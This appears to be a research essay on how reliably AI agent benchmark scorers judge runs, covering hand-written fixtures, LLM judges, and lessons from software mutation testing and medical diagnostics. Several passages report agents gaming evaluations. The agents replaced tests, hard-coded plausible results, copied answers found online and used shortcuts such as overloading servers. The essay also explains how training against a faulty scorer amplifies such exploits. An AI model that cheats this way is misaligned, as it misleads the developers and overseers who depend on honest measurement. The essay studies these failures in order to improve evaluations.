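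CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data from a scientific paper, and the agent must run the code and answer questions about the results. The best agents scored around 20% when the benchmark was built. In late 2025, the developers reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran the same model with different software and questioned some of the failures.

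The developers checked Carlini's results and explained them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025). Changing the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, raised the score from 42% to 78%, and correcting the grading raised it to 95%. The correction involved accepting answers to eight tasks after checking them by hand, and removing one task because its dataset was no longer online. Anthropic's guide gives only the total rise from 42% to 95%, but correcting the grading accounts for 17 of those 53 points.

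Part of the problem was how the scorer decided which numbers to accept. The developers had run each task by hand three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of another run 95% of the time. For three runs with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the usual formula is:

*m* ± 4.30 × *s* × √(1 + 1/3) ≈ *m* ± 5*s*

If the three results are 96.1, 96.2 and 96.3, the scorer accepts anything from about 95.7 to 96.7. But if the code gives exactly the same result each time, *s* is zero and the interval shrinks to a single number. The scorer then rejects an answer that differs even slightly. In Anthropic's example, the expected answer was "96.124991…" and the scorer rejected "96.12".

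The developers calculated the interval from the three manual runs, which were reference solutions, so those runs couldn't also test it. A rounded answer would have been a better test, but the developers don't describe a check of that kind. The case therefore shows scorer errors on model runs, but there is no result on a test fixture to compare them with.

Better agents may also raise the rate of false rejection. According to the developers, Opus 4.5 often solved a task by a correct method that they hadn't expected, and the scorer rejected the solution. If *f* rises along with *p*, the share of fail verdicts that are wrong grows faster than in the table.

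Correcting only one agent's results by hand can make comparisons with other agents unfair. The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists both an automatic score of 77.8% and a hand-checked score of 95.5% for Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5, run with the same scaffold, has only an automatic score of 62.2%. Some of its failures may also be scorer errors, so the fair comparison for now is 77.8% against 62.2%.

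## When do scorers accept work that is wrong?

Suppose the refund benchmark gets a second task. A customer wants to return a toaster after eight months, but the shop accepts returns for only 60 days. The right outcome is no refund, so the developers write a rule that passes any run with no refund in the database. The rule passes an agent that checks the order and explains the refusal, but it also passes an agent that crashes before reading the customer's message.

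τ-bench contains many tasks like this. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, slightly more than the five out of 115 that Zhang and colleagues' empty run passed. A real agent using GPT-4o scored only 35% on the airline tasks, less than an agent that does nothing.

The 35% also reveals little about what the GPT-4o agent can do. If *a* is its success rate on the tasks that an idle agent passes, and *b* is its rate on the rest, then:

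0.35 = 0.38*a* + 0.62*b*

The agent could have solved 56% of the tasks that require some work (*b*) if *a* is zero, or none of them if *a* is 92%.

### Scorers that check too little

Zhu and colleagues reviewed 17 widely used agent benchmarks and earlier reports of faults, and used them to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The checklist includes outcome validity, meaning a run passes if and only if the agent did the task, and task validity, meaning an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability under test. Of the ten benchmarks they applied it to, seven had faults in outcome validity, seven had faults in task validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

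Some of the faults lowered scores. Part of OSWorld relied on live websites that later changed, which cost one agent 28 points on those tasks. The faults in this table raised scores:

| Benchmark | What the scorer doesn't check | Effect | Fixture that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline) | Whether the agent did any work when the right outcome is no change | An idle agent scores 38% | An empty run on every task |
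| τ-bench (airline) | Whether the reply answers the question or merely contains the answer | An agent that outputs all the data scores 40% | A reply containing all the data |
| WebArena | Whether the reply contains irrelevant text as well as the answer | Overestimate of up to 5.2% | A reply listing every possible answer |
| KernelBench | Whether a program works on data of other shapes and memory layouts | Overestimate of about 31 points | A program that works for only one shape |
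| SWE-bench Verified | Whether a fix works on some unusual inputs | Overestimate of about 2% | A fix that fails on one unusual input |
| SWE-Lancer (paid programming jobs) | Whether the tests are still the original ones | An agent that replaces the tests scores 100% | A submission that replaces the tests |

An author can write the first three fixtures in minutes without knowing anything about how agents fail. The checklist calls for developers to report the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing, but KernelBench and OSWorld did not report one.

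The faults in KernelBench and SWE-bench Verified are harder to find because only a fixture that is almost right can expose them. In one SWE-bench task, the charting library seaborn failed to fit a curve when some data were missing. The test removes the x and y values from the same rows. One agent's fix dropped missing values from each column separately and stopped with an error if the columns then had different lengths. It passed the test, although it doesn't work when a row has only one of the two values. SWE-bench's own two fixtures, the original code and the real fix, can't expose this fault in the test.

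Earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite found that agents could pass about 5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with a wrong fix. Even a small error can change the order of agents with similar scores. The wrong fixes raised scores by only about 2%, but they made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong (an appendix gives 40.9%).

In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors, and the benchmark compares each program's output with that of a reference program on random inputs. Zhu and colleagues had the model o3-mini look for flaws in a sample of the programs and write extra tests, which they checked by hand. They ran these tests on a large existing set of programs and found that KernelBench had overestimated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points.

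Some of KernelBench's random inputs couldn't have revealed a mistake. One task computes relu(*x* − 2), which equals *x* − 2 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. If every *x* lies between 0 and 1, the right answer is always 0, so a program that ignores its input and returns zeros passes. Such a program would have been easy to write by hand as a test case for the scorer.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security holes in websites. One scoring rule checked whether a certain command appeared in the database log, but not whether the database had run it, and this raised scores by 32.5%. A hand-written example with the command in a harmless place would have exposed the fault. Another fault was found only when agents attempted the tasks and consistently passed one type of attack. The agents were reaching a server directly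 instead of making the website contact it, and blocking this shortcut lowered success rates by 10%.

### Scores that measure less than people claim

A scorer can apply its rules correctly and still mislead if people take its score to mean more than the rules check. The refund scorer reads only the kettle order, so a run passes even if the agent refunds the kettle correctly and then refunds a stranger's order too. According to Zhu and colleagues, OSWorld's scorer has the same weakness, since it doesn't check for harmful changes outside the task.

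In programming, people often take a benchmark score as the share of real software issues that an agent can resolve. METR's *Research Update* describes an August 2025 study of this assumption, in which an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects without seeing the tests that the projects' developers had written. On average, 38% of its runs passed those tests (95% interval 19% to 57%). METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes and found that none could be added to the project's code without substantial extra work.

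However, 11 of those changes had already failed the tests, so only four are evidence about false acceptance. With none of four ready, the true share of test-passing changes that a project could merge might still be as high as 53%. The table shows how many changes had each problem:

| Problem | Changes that passed the tests (4) | Changes that failed them (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
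| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other poor code quality | 50% | 64% |

Except for the one in the first row, the problems were about as common in changes that passed the tests as in changes that failed. The test results therefore seem to be weak evidence of documentation or code quality, though the sample is tiny. METR estimated that the four changes would take 26 minutes each to fix, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for a person to do one of the tasks from scratch.

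METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger, later study. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) This time, four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged, and METR didn't tell them which changes were written by humans and which by models.

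The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a change is bad. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 0.68:

corrected rate = approval rate ÷ 0.68

For example, if the maintainers approved 34% of a model's changes, its corrected rate would be 50%. Even after this correction, models scored on average 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge. The true gap is smaller if the maintainers recognised some of the human changes from their own projects, because the 68% approval rate for human changes would then be too high.

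The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments affects estimates of what agents can do. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, but 8 minutes when it meant maintainers accepting the work. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the problems. Newer models may also do better, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most recent one in the study.

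Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the issue or broke other code, and a scorer that passes those is wrong by any standard. Others only had poor style, and whether a scorer was wrong to pass them depends on what a pass means. Whoever writes a fixture for such a change has to decide that first. For example, a working change without documentation should pass if a pass means only that the code works, but not if it means the project could merge the change.

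### LLM judges and partly finished work

Judges can be too generous with work that only partly meets a requirement. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested which values agents favour when two values conflict in a task. An LLM judge scored each criterion 0 if the agent hadn't met it, 1 if it partly had and 2 if it clearly had. Psychologists scored the same 100 runs, on 1,080 criteria in total, and the judge's score matched theirs on 91.8% of the criteria. When the scores differed, the psychologists most often gave a 1 and the judge a 2. The psychologists were told to give the lower score when in doubt, so this pattern could also arise if the judge followed that rule less strictly.

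In the kettle task, a judge might have to check that the reply states the refund and explains the $6 fee. If an agent writes only "your $34 refund is on its way", a lenient judge could give it full marks even though it doesn't explain the fee. The same judge would correctly score fixtures with a complete reply or no reply, so only a fixture with a partial reply would reveal the problem.

Judges can be accurate on individual criteria. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a mobile phone according to the user's preferences, a judge agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of the criteria in 100 runs. But a run has to meet several criteria. If there were eight and the judge's errors were independent, it would agree with the annotators on all eight only about 70% of the time. A single error doesn't always change the verdict, because a run that clearly fails three criteria still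 fails if the judge wrongly accepts one of them. Wrongly accepting a criterion does the most damage when it is the only one the run failed, because the whole run then passes.

A scorer can also agree with people on overall scores but disagree about the reasons. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), 50 people and an LLM judge rated conversations from 1 to 5, and their ratings correlated at 0.84. They also marked which bad behaviours they had seen from a list, and there the judge's F1 against the majority of the human raters was only 0.11. The judge's overall ratings might satisfy a developer, but these results give little reason to trust it to detect a particular bad behaviour.

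### Shortcuts that the authors didn't expect

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used an LLM-based tool to search its old evaluation logs for cheating, and its staff confirmed each successful case by hand. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) defines cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the evaluator wanted to measure and how the evaluation works, whether or not the model knew it was breaking a rule. The paper separates cases where an agent finds the answer from cases where it exploits the scoring.

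| Benchmark | What agents did | Minimum share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a later version of the code that contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Removed checks from the code, or wrote code that suited only the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Overloaded the server instead of exploiting the security hole | 4.8% |

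These are minimum figures because the search tool may have missed some cases. The averages also hide large differences between models. The 0.2% for SWE-bench Verified is five cases in about 2,490 runs by five models, and CAISI found that all five cases came from o4-mini. The rate for o4-mini was therefore 1%, with no cases found for the other four models. On CVE-Bench, several models found loopholes in the same few tasks.

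Attempts to game the scorer failed much more often than they succeeded. Some agents edited the test files in SWE-bench Verified, for instance, but this had no effect because the scorer restores the original files before grading. SWE-Lancer had no such protection, so similar edits could have earned full marks.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found more examples. They collected 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks and had a language model check 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks against a list of behaviours. In eight cases, the agent found the official answer online. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, some agents passed tests by writing plausible results directly into their code instead of calculating them.

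The team also looked at τ-bench, whose official software includes an agent that sees worked examples before it starts. Some of those examples were real benchmark tasks, but the team discovered this only after paying for the runs and had to discard the results. In such a case, the scorer may be right that the agent reached the correct end state, but the score no longer measures what the agent can do on a new task.

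An author who thinks of one of these shortcuts can write a fixture for it. A submission with invented results is easy to write, and it resembles the one that exposed ComtradeBench's fault. A copied answer is harder to test for, because it is identical to one the agent worked out. A scorer that reads only the answer has to score both the same, so the author must block access to the answer or have the scorer read the whole trajectory. Even reading the whole trajectory may not be enough, since one of the monitors METR tested on MALT did so and missed a blatant case of cheating.

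### Training and selection against a scorer

Most differences between hand-written examples and agent trajectories arise independently of the scorer. An agent that looks up an order twice, for example, would do so even if the scorer penalised it. But when developers train a model to earn high scores, the scorer affects how the model behaves, because any behaviour it wrongly accepts earns the same reward as correct work.

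Suppose a model attempts a hard task many times. Of its runs, 2% are correct, 1% exploit a fault in the scorer, and 97% fail. The developers keep the 3% that passed and train the model to imitate them. If the training works perfectly, a third of the new model's runs will exploit the fault. In general, if a share *c* of runs are correct and a share *x* exploit the fault, the new share of exploits is:

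*x* ÷ (*c* + *x*)

On an easier task where half of the runs are correct, the same 1% of exploits would grow to only about 2%. So the danger is greatest on tasks that the model can rarely do properly. This example simplifies how developers train models, but other methods that reward a pass also tend to increase the share of exploits.

The scorer hasn't changed in this example and would still give every fixture the same verdict. In the formula *E* = Σ *w*ₖ*e*ₖ, its error rate *e*ₖ on each kind of run stays the same, but training raises the share *w*ₖ of the runs that it wrongly accepts. Its overall error rate *E* therefore rises from 1% on the old model's runs to 33% on the new model's. Measuring its accuracy on the old model's runs would not have predicted this rise.

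Choosing between agents can have a similar effect without any training. Suppose one version of an agent does 60% of tasks correctly and never exploits the scorer, while another does 57% correctly and exploits the scorer on another 5%. The second scores 62%, so a developer who chooses by score will pick it, although it is worse. METR's 2025 study warns that repeatedly improving agents against automatic scores could amplify such exploitation. CAISI's *Background* adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair to models that follow the intent of the instructions.

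Some evidence suggests that newer and more capable models exploit scorers more. CAISI found three Cybench runs in which GPT-5 succeeded by finding an answer online, compared with one for its predecessor, o3. CAISI also cites an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to pass without cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

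But the pattern isn't consistent. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini exploited the tests, while CAISI found no case of o3 or GPT-5 doing so. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of training, since the models differ in many other ways, but they do show that a scorer can face shortcuts from one model that it never faced from another.

Some developers now look for shortcuts both before and after they release a benchmark. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning results. Its developers first ran a pilot study and changed the set-up to close the shortcuts that agents had used. A separate agent now inspects every later run for attempts to game the score. This second check is needed because the pilot could reveal only the shortcuts that its own agents found.

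## Under what conditions does accuracy carry over?

Not every scorer does badly on model runs. Dong and colleagues, for instance, found no errors in 24 failed runs on WorkArena, whose scorer checks particular records in office software. Five conditions might explain why some scorers hold up better than others:

- The scorer reads a structured end state, such as a database record, and ignores the wording and the route.
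- The task has only one correct outcome.
- The agent's output stays close to the reference solution.
- The instructions state everything that the scorer checks.
- Nothing rewards the agent for exploiting the scorer's errors.

### What a guarantee would require

Write *s*(*t*) for the part of a trajectory *t* that the scorer reads. A scorer written in code gives the same verdict whenever it reads the same thing. So if a model run *t* and a fixture *f* have *s*(*t*) = *s*(*f*), they get the same verdict. If they also deserve the same verdict, a scorer that is right about the fixture is right about the run. A perfect fixture result would therefore guarantee correct verdicts on all model runs if two requirements held:

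- Coverage: for every model run *t*, there is a fixture *f* with *s*(*t*) = *s*(*f*).
- Sufficiency: whenever *s*(*t*) = *s*(*f*), the run and the fixture deserve the same verdict.

If the refund scorer read only the list of refunds on the kettle order, the reference solution would cover any run that left a single $34 refund, whether the run took four steps or forty. But coverage would still fail for the agent that corrected its own mistake, because no fixture ends with refunds of $30 and $4. Sufficiency would fail too, because the run that skips the eligibility check leaves the same $34 refund as the reference solution but should get a different verdict.

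Reading more of the trajectory gives a scorer more of the information it needs, but the hand-written examples then have to cover more combinations. For instance, once the scorer also reads whether the check came before the payment, it can distinguish a run that skipped the check from the reference solution. If the scorer applies a simple rule, the examples don't need to match real runs exactly, because anyone who reads the code can see that it treats a $41 refund like a $40 one. Reading the code can't show this for an LLM judge that reads the whole transcript. Hardly any run matches an example word for word, so the developer has to assume that the judge treats similar trajectories alike.

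### End states and single outcomes

A structured end state helps with coverage because many routes lead to the same few end states. The scorer must still ignore any values the task doesn't specify, such as the wording of the refund's "reason" field.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) provides a useful comparison because it scores the same repairs in two ways. Language models plant bugs in correct programs, and the models under test try to fix them with as few edits as possible. The first score uses unit tests to check how the repaired program behaves. The second, recall, is the share of planted bugs that the model fixed. To calculate recall, the software matches each edit to a planted bug by the edit's position and surroundings, puts the edit into a program where all the other bugs are already fixed, and runs the tests.

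The researchers inspected a sample of patches that had passed the unit tests but had an imperfect score on one of the edit-based measures. Recall was below 1 for 16.5% of them. In 70% of those cases, the program was correct, but the model had rewritten so much that the software couldn't match its edits to the bugs. In another 20%, the bug had more than one minimal fix. So the measure based on reference edits often scored patches too low when they had passed the unit tests.

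These programs could be written correctly in many ways, but all correct versions behaved the same on the tested inputs. The single-outcome condition therefore has to hold for whatever the scorer checks, whether text or behaviour. It did not hold for the markdownify task, where two behaviours were safe but the maintainers' test accepted only one.

A single correct outcome can also be too easy to reach. For example, an agent that does nothing passes the toaster task. Having a single correct outcome protects against false acceptance only when an agent is unlikely to reach that outcome without doing the work.

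### Instructions that match the scorer

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* tests what happens when the instructions leave out something the scorer measures. Its other edit-based measure, precision, is roughly the share of a model's edits that were needed to fix the bug. The researchers usually prompted the models to make minimal edits, but on a sample of the bugs they removed that request and let the models debug freely.

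The scoring rule was the same under both prompts, but precision fell substantially for every model, by 40 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to below 20% for GPT-5.1-Codex. A test on hand-written examples would have given the same result under either prompt, because a hand-written minimal patch is minimal regardless of the instructions.

Models may not make minimal edits even when the prompt asks for them. With such a prompt, GPT-5.1-Codex had a precision of only 39.7% on the main set of single-line bugs. But when the prompt states the requirement, a low score fairly measures whether the model followed its instructions.

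Task descriptions often need repair before this condition holds. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of tasks on a simulated iPhone, such as finding a restaurant order and the matching bank charge. People carried out all 175 candidate tasks by hand, and 44 needed corrections. Some mentioned flight routes that didn't exist, and others had scoring criteria that depended on a state the app could never reach.

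### Output that stays close to the reference

The unit tests in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* catch every planted bug, because the researchers discarded any bug that didn't make a test fail. This doesn't show whether the tests also catch the mistakes that models make, which the researchers checked in two ways.

Programmers with more than five years of Python experience reviewed a random sample of 100 patches that had passed the tests and found no incorrect ones. With a sample of 100, the true share of incorrect patches among those that passed could still be as high as 3%.

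They then submitted 216 passing patches that differed from the original correct program, 24 from each of nine models, to LeetCode, a programming-practice site with its own, more extensive hidden tests. LeetCode rejected four, or 1.85% (95% interval 0.7% to 4.7%).

Sensitivity would be about 95% if every patch that fails the unit tests is faulty and about 72% of patches pass, which is the average for the nine models. That is slightly lower than the 100% on planted bugs.

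According to the researchers, the false-acceptance rate is low because a model repairing a program starts from something almost correct. If it changes only a few lines, it has little opportunity to introduce a mistake that the tests don't cover. For programs written from scratch, they cite a false-acceptance rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101, though with samples this small, chance could account for part of the difference.

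The four rejected patches fit this explanation. Their average precision was 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the accepted ones, so the models had rewritten more code unnecessarily. Four patches are too few to establish the pattern, and the researchers present it as a hypothesis. They also didn't submit any failed patches to LeetCode, so the result doesn't measure false rejection.

Accuracy on hand-written examples most plausibly carries over to agent trajectories when the task allows little variation. A refund agent with four tools can repeat or reorder calls, but it can't produce a new kind of database record. An agent that builds a circuit simulator from a specification, however, might use a design that nobody considered when writing the benchmark.

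### A judge checked on three models

Jang and colleagues score runs with an LLM judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, which reads the screenshots, the actions and the agent's final answer. They first compared the judge with human annotators on 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6. They later collected human labels for 32 runs by each of two other models.

| Model that produced the runs | Runs | Judge agreed with people | 95% interval | κ |
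|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 128 | 89% | 83% to 93% | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32 | 75% | 58% to 87% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 32 | 81% | 65% to 91% | 0.60 |

The last column is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two scorers each passing about half of the runs at random would agree about half the time, so 75% agreement on the Gemini runs is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

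The published pass rates let us calculate which way the judge erred on the new runs. People passed 28 of the 64 runs, and the judge rejected 9 of those. It accepted 5 of the 36 that people failed. Its specificity was therefore 19 out of 28, or 68%, which would be a serious problem for a benchmark.

However, the change of model may not explain the whole drop in agreement. Only one person labelled each new set, without the calibration that the original four annotators had. Even on the Opus runs, the judge's agreement with individual annotators ranged from 83% to 96%. The 81% for GPT-5.4 Mini is just below that range, and with only 32 runs, the 75% for Gemini could also partly reflect a stricter or more lenient annotator.

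This check compares model runs with each other, not with hand-written fixtures. But if a judge's accuracy varies between models, a single accuracy figure from fixtures can't be right for all of them.

On the Opus runs in the same study, the judge and the annotators never disagreed about whether the agent had tapped or selected the right item, but they disagreed on 15.1% of criteria about what the agent reported. This does not establish that judges are reliable on observable facts. There were only 27 criteria about taps and selections, so the true disagreement rate for them could be as high as about 10%. Disagreement was also 11.5% on the 270 criteria about opening an app, which is just as visible on a screen.

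### Artificial faults in software testing

Software researchers have studied a similar question for decades. A test suite scores programs much as an agent scorer scores trajectories. Real faults are often too scarce for an experiment, so researchers plant faults by hand or generate mutants. Generating mutants, the software equivalent of fault injection, means automatically making one small change to a copy of a program, such as deleting a statement or replacing a "−" with a "+".

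Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared these kinds of fault. Only one of their programs, Space, had real faults. It was about 5,900 lines of code from the European Space Agency, with 38 faults that people had found during testing and use. The other seven programs were much smaller, and other researchers had planted faults in them by hand. For each program, they generated mutants, drew 5,000 random test suites of 100 tests each, and recorded the share of mutants and the share of other faults that each suite caught.

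On Space, the typical suite caught 75% of the mutants and 76% of the real faults. On the other seven programs, suites caught a larger share of the mutants than of the hand-planted faults, with average gaps of 6 to 34 percentage points. On one, the typical suite caught 93% of the mutants but only 68% of the hand-planted faults.

Andrews and colleagues concluded that mutants were good substitutes for real faults and that hand-planted faults were unrealistically hard to detect. The people who planted the faults tried to make them realistic, but then discarded 38% of the original set because too many tests caught them and another 18% because too few did. A test suite would therefore look worse on these faults than on real ones.

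A test on hand-written examples can therefore underestimate how many ordinary faults a scorer catches. This may happen if the examples contain only subtle faults, such as a refund that is a cent too high. If they contain only obvious faults, the test will probably overestimate that number.

The evidence that hand-planted faults are harder to detect than real ones is indirect, because no program in the study had both. The program Space also differs from the others in size. A later replication with a different mutation tool found only a weak relationship between mutants and real faults on Space.

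*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) reports a much larger study, with 230,000 mutants and 357 real faults from five Java programs. For each fault, the researchers took a test suite that missed it and added one of the developers' tests that caught it. If mutants are good substitutes, the improved suite should also catch at least one more mutant.

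The new test caught additional mutants for 73% of the real faults, but none for the other 95. Just and colleagues judged that better ways of generating mutants could cover 32 of these 95 faults, but that no obvious kind of small change could represent the other 63. In 37 of those 63, the programmer had used a wrong or oversimplified algorithm.

An agent may follow the wrong plan from the start of a run. For example, if a refund agent misreads the request and arranges an exchange, every later step may be sensible given that mistake. Changing one step of a correct trajectory doesn't produce such a run.

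Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites automatically and found that suites that caught more mutants tended to catch more real faults. The relationship held when they compared suites only on the code that both covered. They didn't control for the number of tests, though, and a larger suite is likely to catch more mutants and more real faults. The result supports using artificial faults to choose between two scorers more than to estimate how many real faults either will miss.

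These studies are closely comparable to agent scoring when the scorer is a test suite, as in SWE-bench. But they measure only whether tests catch faulty programs, not whether tests reject correct programs written in a different way.

### Healthy programs that failed

*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) provides evidence on both kinds of error. The tool runs 18 checks on a neural network before training to find bugs that don't crash the program, such as a layer that the code defines but never uses.

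An early version of the tool had passed its own test suite and a trial on randomly generated networks. Gwardys then ran it on 103 networks from public libraries and a few hand-written ones, with no planted bugs. It failed 63 of 306 runs, involving 21 networks, and crashed on one network. Inspecting these results revealed seven defects in the tool.

One defect in torchtest2 was a false alarm on networks that begin with certain layers switched off, which is a common design. Some parameters in these networks don't change in the first training step as a result, and torchtest2 treated this as a broken training procedure. The randomly generated networks never triggered the false alarm because none of them had this design.

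After repairing the tool, Gwardys tested it again on different kinds of network:

| Networks | Planted bugs caught | Networks failed without a planted bug |
|---|---|---|
| 600 randomly generated | 81% | 0 |
| 103 used to repair the tool | 78% | 4 |
| 191 not used in development | 78% | 11 |

A bug counts as caught in the middle column only if the tool failed the faulty version and passed the original. By that measure, sensitivity carried over almost perfectly from the random networks to the real ones.

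Specificity carried over less well, although not every failure in the last column is a false rejection. One of the 4 networks had a bug that made its prediction for one image depend on which other images it processed at the same time. Gwardys also repeated the test on the 191 unseen networks with different random seeds, bringing the total that failed at least once to 14. Five of those were false rejections, eight reflected something true about the network, and one came from the experimental set-up.

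The results probably differ because a planted bug is much the same in any network, while correct real networks vary in ways that the random ones don't. Similarly, Mohammadi's order rule caught its planted fault but wrongly failed correct runs that contained harmless repeated calls.

The high sensitivity also applies only to the kinds of bug that Gwardys planted. torchtest2 caught all 20 realistic bugs that Gwardys wrote by hand, but Gwardys developed the tool and chose the sample. Two independent collections contained 27 real bugs that didn't crash the program, and only 6 were of a kind the tool could detect. Gwardys reproduced 5 of the 6, and the tool flagged all 5. Most of the other 21 were outside the network, for example in the code that loads the data.

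Unlike torchtest2, which can reasonably leave data loading to another tool, an agent benchmark's scorer has to detect every kind of failure that makes a run unsuccessful.

### Clear cases in medicine

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test. The easy method is to try it on patients known to have the disease and on a separate group of healthy people. But doctors use the test on people who might have the disease. Some have a mild form that is easy to miss, while others have a different illness with similar symptoms.

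Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, examined 184 studies of 218 diagnostic tests to find out which designs went with higher reported accuracy. They measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio:

DOR = [sensitivity ÷ (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity ÷ (1 − specificity)]

The diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) was about 3.0 times as high in studies with a separate control group as in studies of ordinary patients (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5). A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity in ordinary use has a DOR of 4 × 4 = 16. A study that overestimated the DOR as 48 would put both sensitivity and specificity at about 87%, if it inflated them equally.

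Fixtures resemble this design. The $40 refund corresponds to a patient who clearly has the disease, and the reference solution corresponds to a healthy volunteer. The fixture test includes no case like the agent that pays $30 and then $4, which is more like a patient with confusing symptoms.

Lijmer and colleagues found a smaller effect when the people who decided whether a patient was really ill already knew the test result. Studies with this flaw reported a diagnostic odds ratio about 1.3 times that of blinded studies, although the confidence interval, 1.0 to 1.9, is also consistent with no effect. A scorer's author is in a similar position when labelling a fixture, because the author knows which verdict the rules will give.

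The size of the medical effect can't serve as a correction for scorers, because it comes from comparing different studies, which may have differed in other ways. Dividing by 3 also doesn't work for a scorer with a perfect fixture result, because its DOR is infinite. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation*, which also covers later evidence, reports that study design generally affected sensitivity more than specificity, whereas in Gwardys's experiments the drop was in specificity.

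Four hand-written trajectories have much less natural variation than the healthy volunteers in a medical study, who are real people of different ages, weights and medical histories. Runs that a scorer wrongly accepts can also become more common when developers train or select agents by their scores, whereas an illness doesn't become more common because a test misses it.

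## How can fixtures be written so that their results carry over better?

The refund benchmark's developers tested their scorer on one correct solution and three simple failures. They could make that test much harder before any agent attempts the task, although the evidence is better for some kinds of fixture than for others.

### Writing down the requirement

The developers should start by listing what a correct run has to achieve, without describing how they would do it themselves. This is hard. For *AgentVidBench*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) had people answer 100 questions about videos and explain how they found each answer. 85 of the explanations included details of the person's own route, such as a timestamp or the name of a tool. The researchers then had GPT-5 turn each explanation into a list of the evidence an agent needs, for example "read the model code" instead of "use the text-recognition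 tool to read the model code". Only one of the 100 lists still contained a detail of the route.

In the kettle example, one requirement is that the agent finds out that the order is eligible before it pays. Calling the look-up tool and then the eligibility tool is one route to meeting that requirement.

The list also forces the developers to decide unclear cases, such as the agent that refunds $30 and then $4. If the shop says it wants a single payment, the developers can add that to the policy the agent receives, and the scorer is then right to fail the run.

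### Correct solutions by other people

Next, the developers ask several colleagues to do the task with the agent's tools and instructions, without showing them the scorer or the reference solution. This reduces the risk that one person's oversights end up in both the scorer and its fixtures. One colleague might skip the look-up, and another might check the order twice.

If a share *q* of correct solutions would be wrongly failed by the scorer, the chance that at least one of *n* independent solutions exposes the fault is:

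1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If a fault affects 20% of correct solutions, one solution has a 20% chance of exposing it, five have a 67% chance and ten have an 89% chance. The real chances may be lower, because people's solutions probably vary less than agents' do.

Rereading the rules is a weak substitute, because wrong entries are easier to notice than missing ones. In an experiment from *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, language models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. After a correction for false alarms, the models detected 30% of the wrong answers that researchers had added but only 9% of the correct answers that researchers had removed.

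The same study measured how much a single known correct solution helps when a model writes the scorer. Models wrote test suites for 164 short Python problems, and the researchers ran the suites on 1,560 programs that had already passed much more thorough tests. For most of the models, the suites wrongly rejected 58–92% of these programs. Keeping only the suites that accepted the known correct solution reduced false rejections to 5% or less, but it meant discarding 61–95% of the suites.

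Many of the discarded suites could be repaired. The models had mostly chosen good inputs but miscalculated the outputs, so the researchers ran the reference solution on those inputs and copied its results into the tests. The table shows what happened to the suites written by Qwen2.5-14B.

| Treatment of the suites | Suites kept | Correct programs by Qwen models rejected | Correct programs by other models rejected | Wrong programs caught |
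|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep those that accept the reference | 21% | 1.0% | 6.4% | 95.1% |
| Repair the outputs, then do the same check | 69% | 3.6% | 7.5% | 94.6% |

The suites rejected more correct programs when those programs came from other model families. For Mistral 7B's repaired suites, the share of correct programs rejected rose from 5.9% to 16.1%. Even after the check, the suites required some incidental features of one way of writing the program. A solution by someone with a different style is therefore a harder test of a suite than a second solution by the same author.

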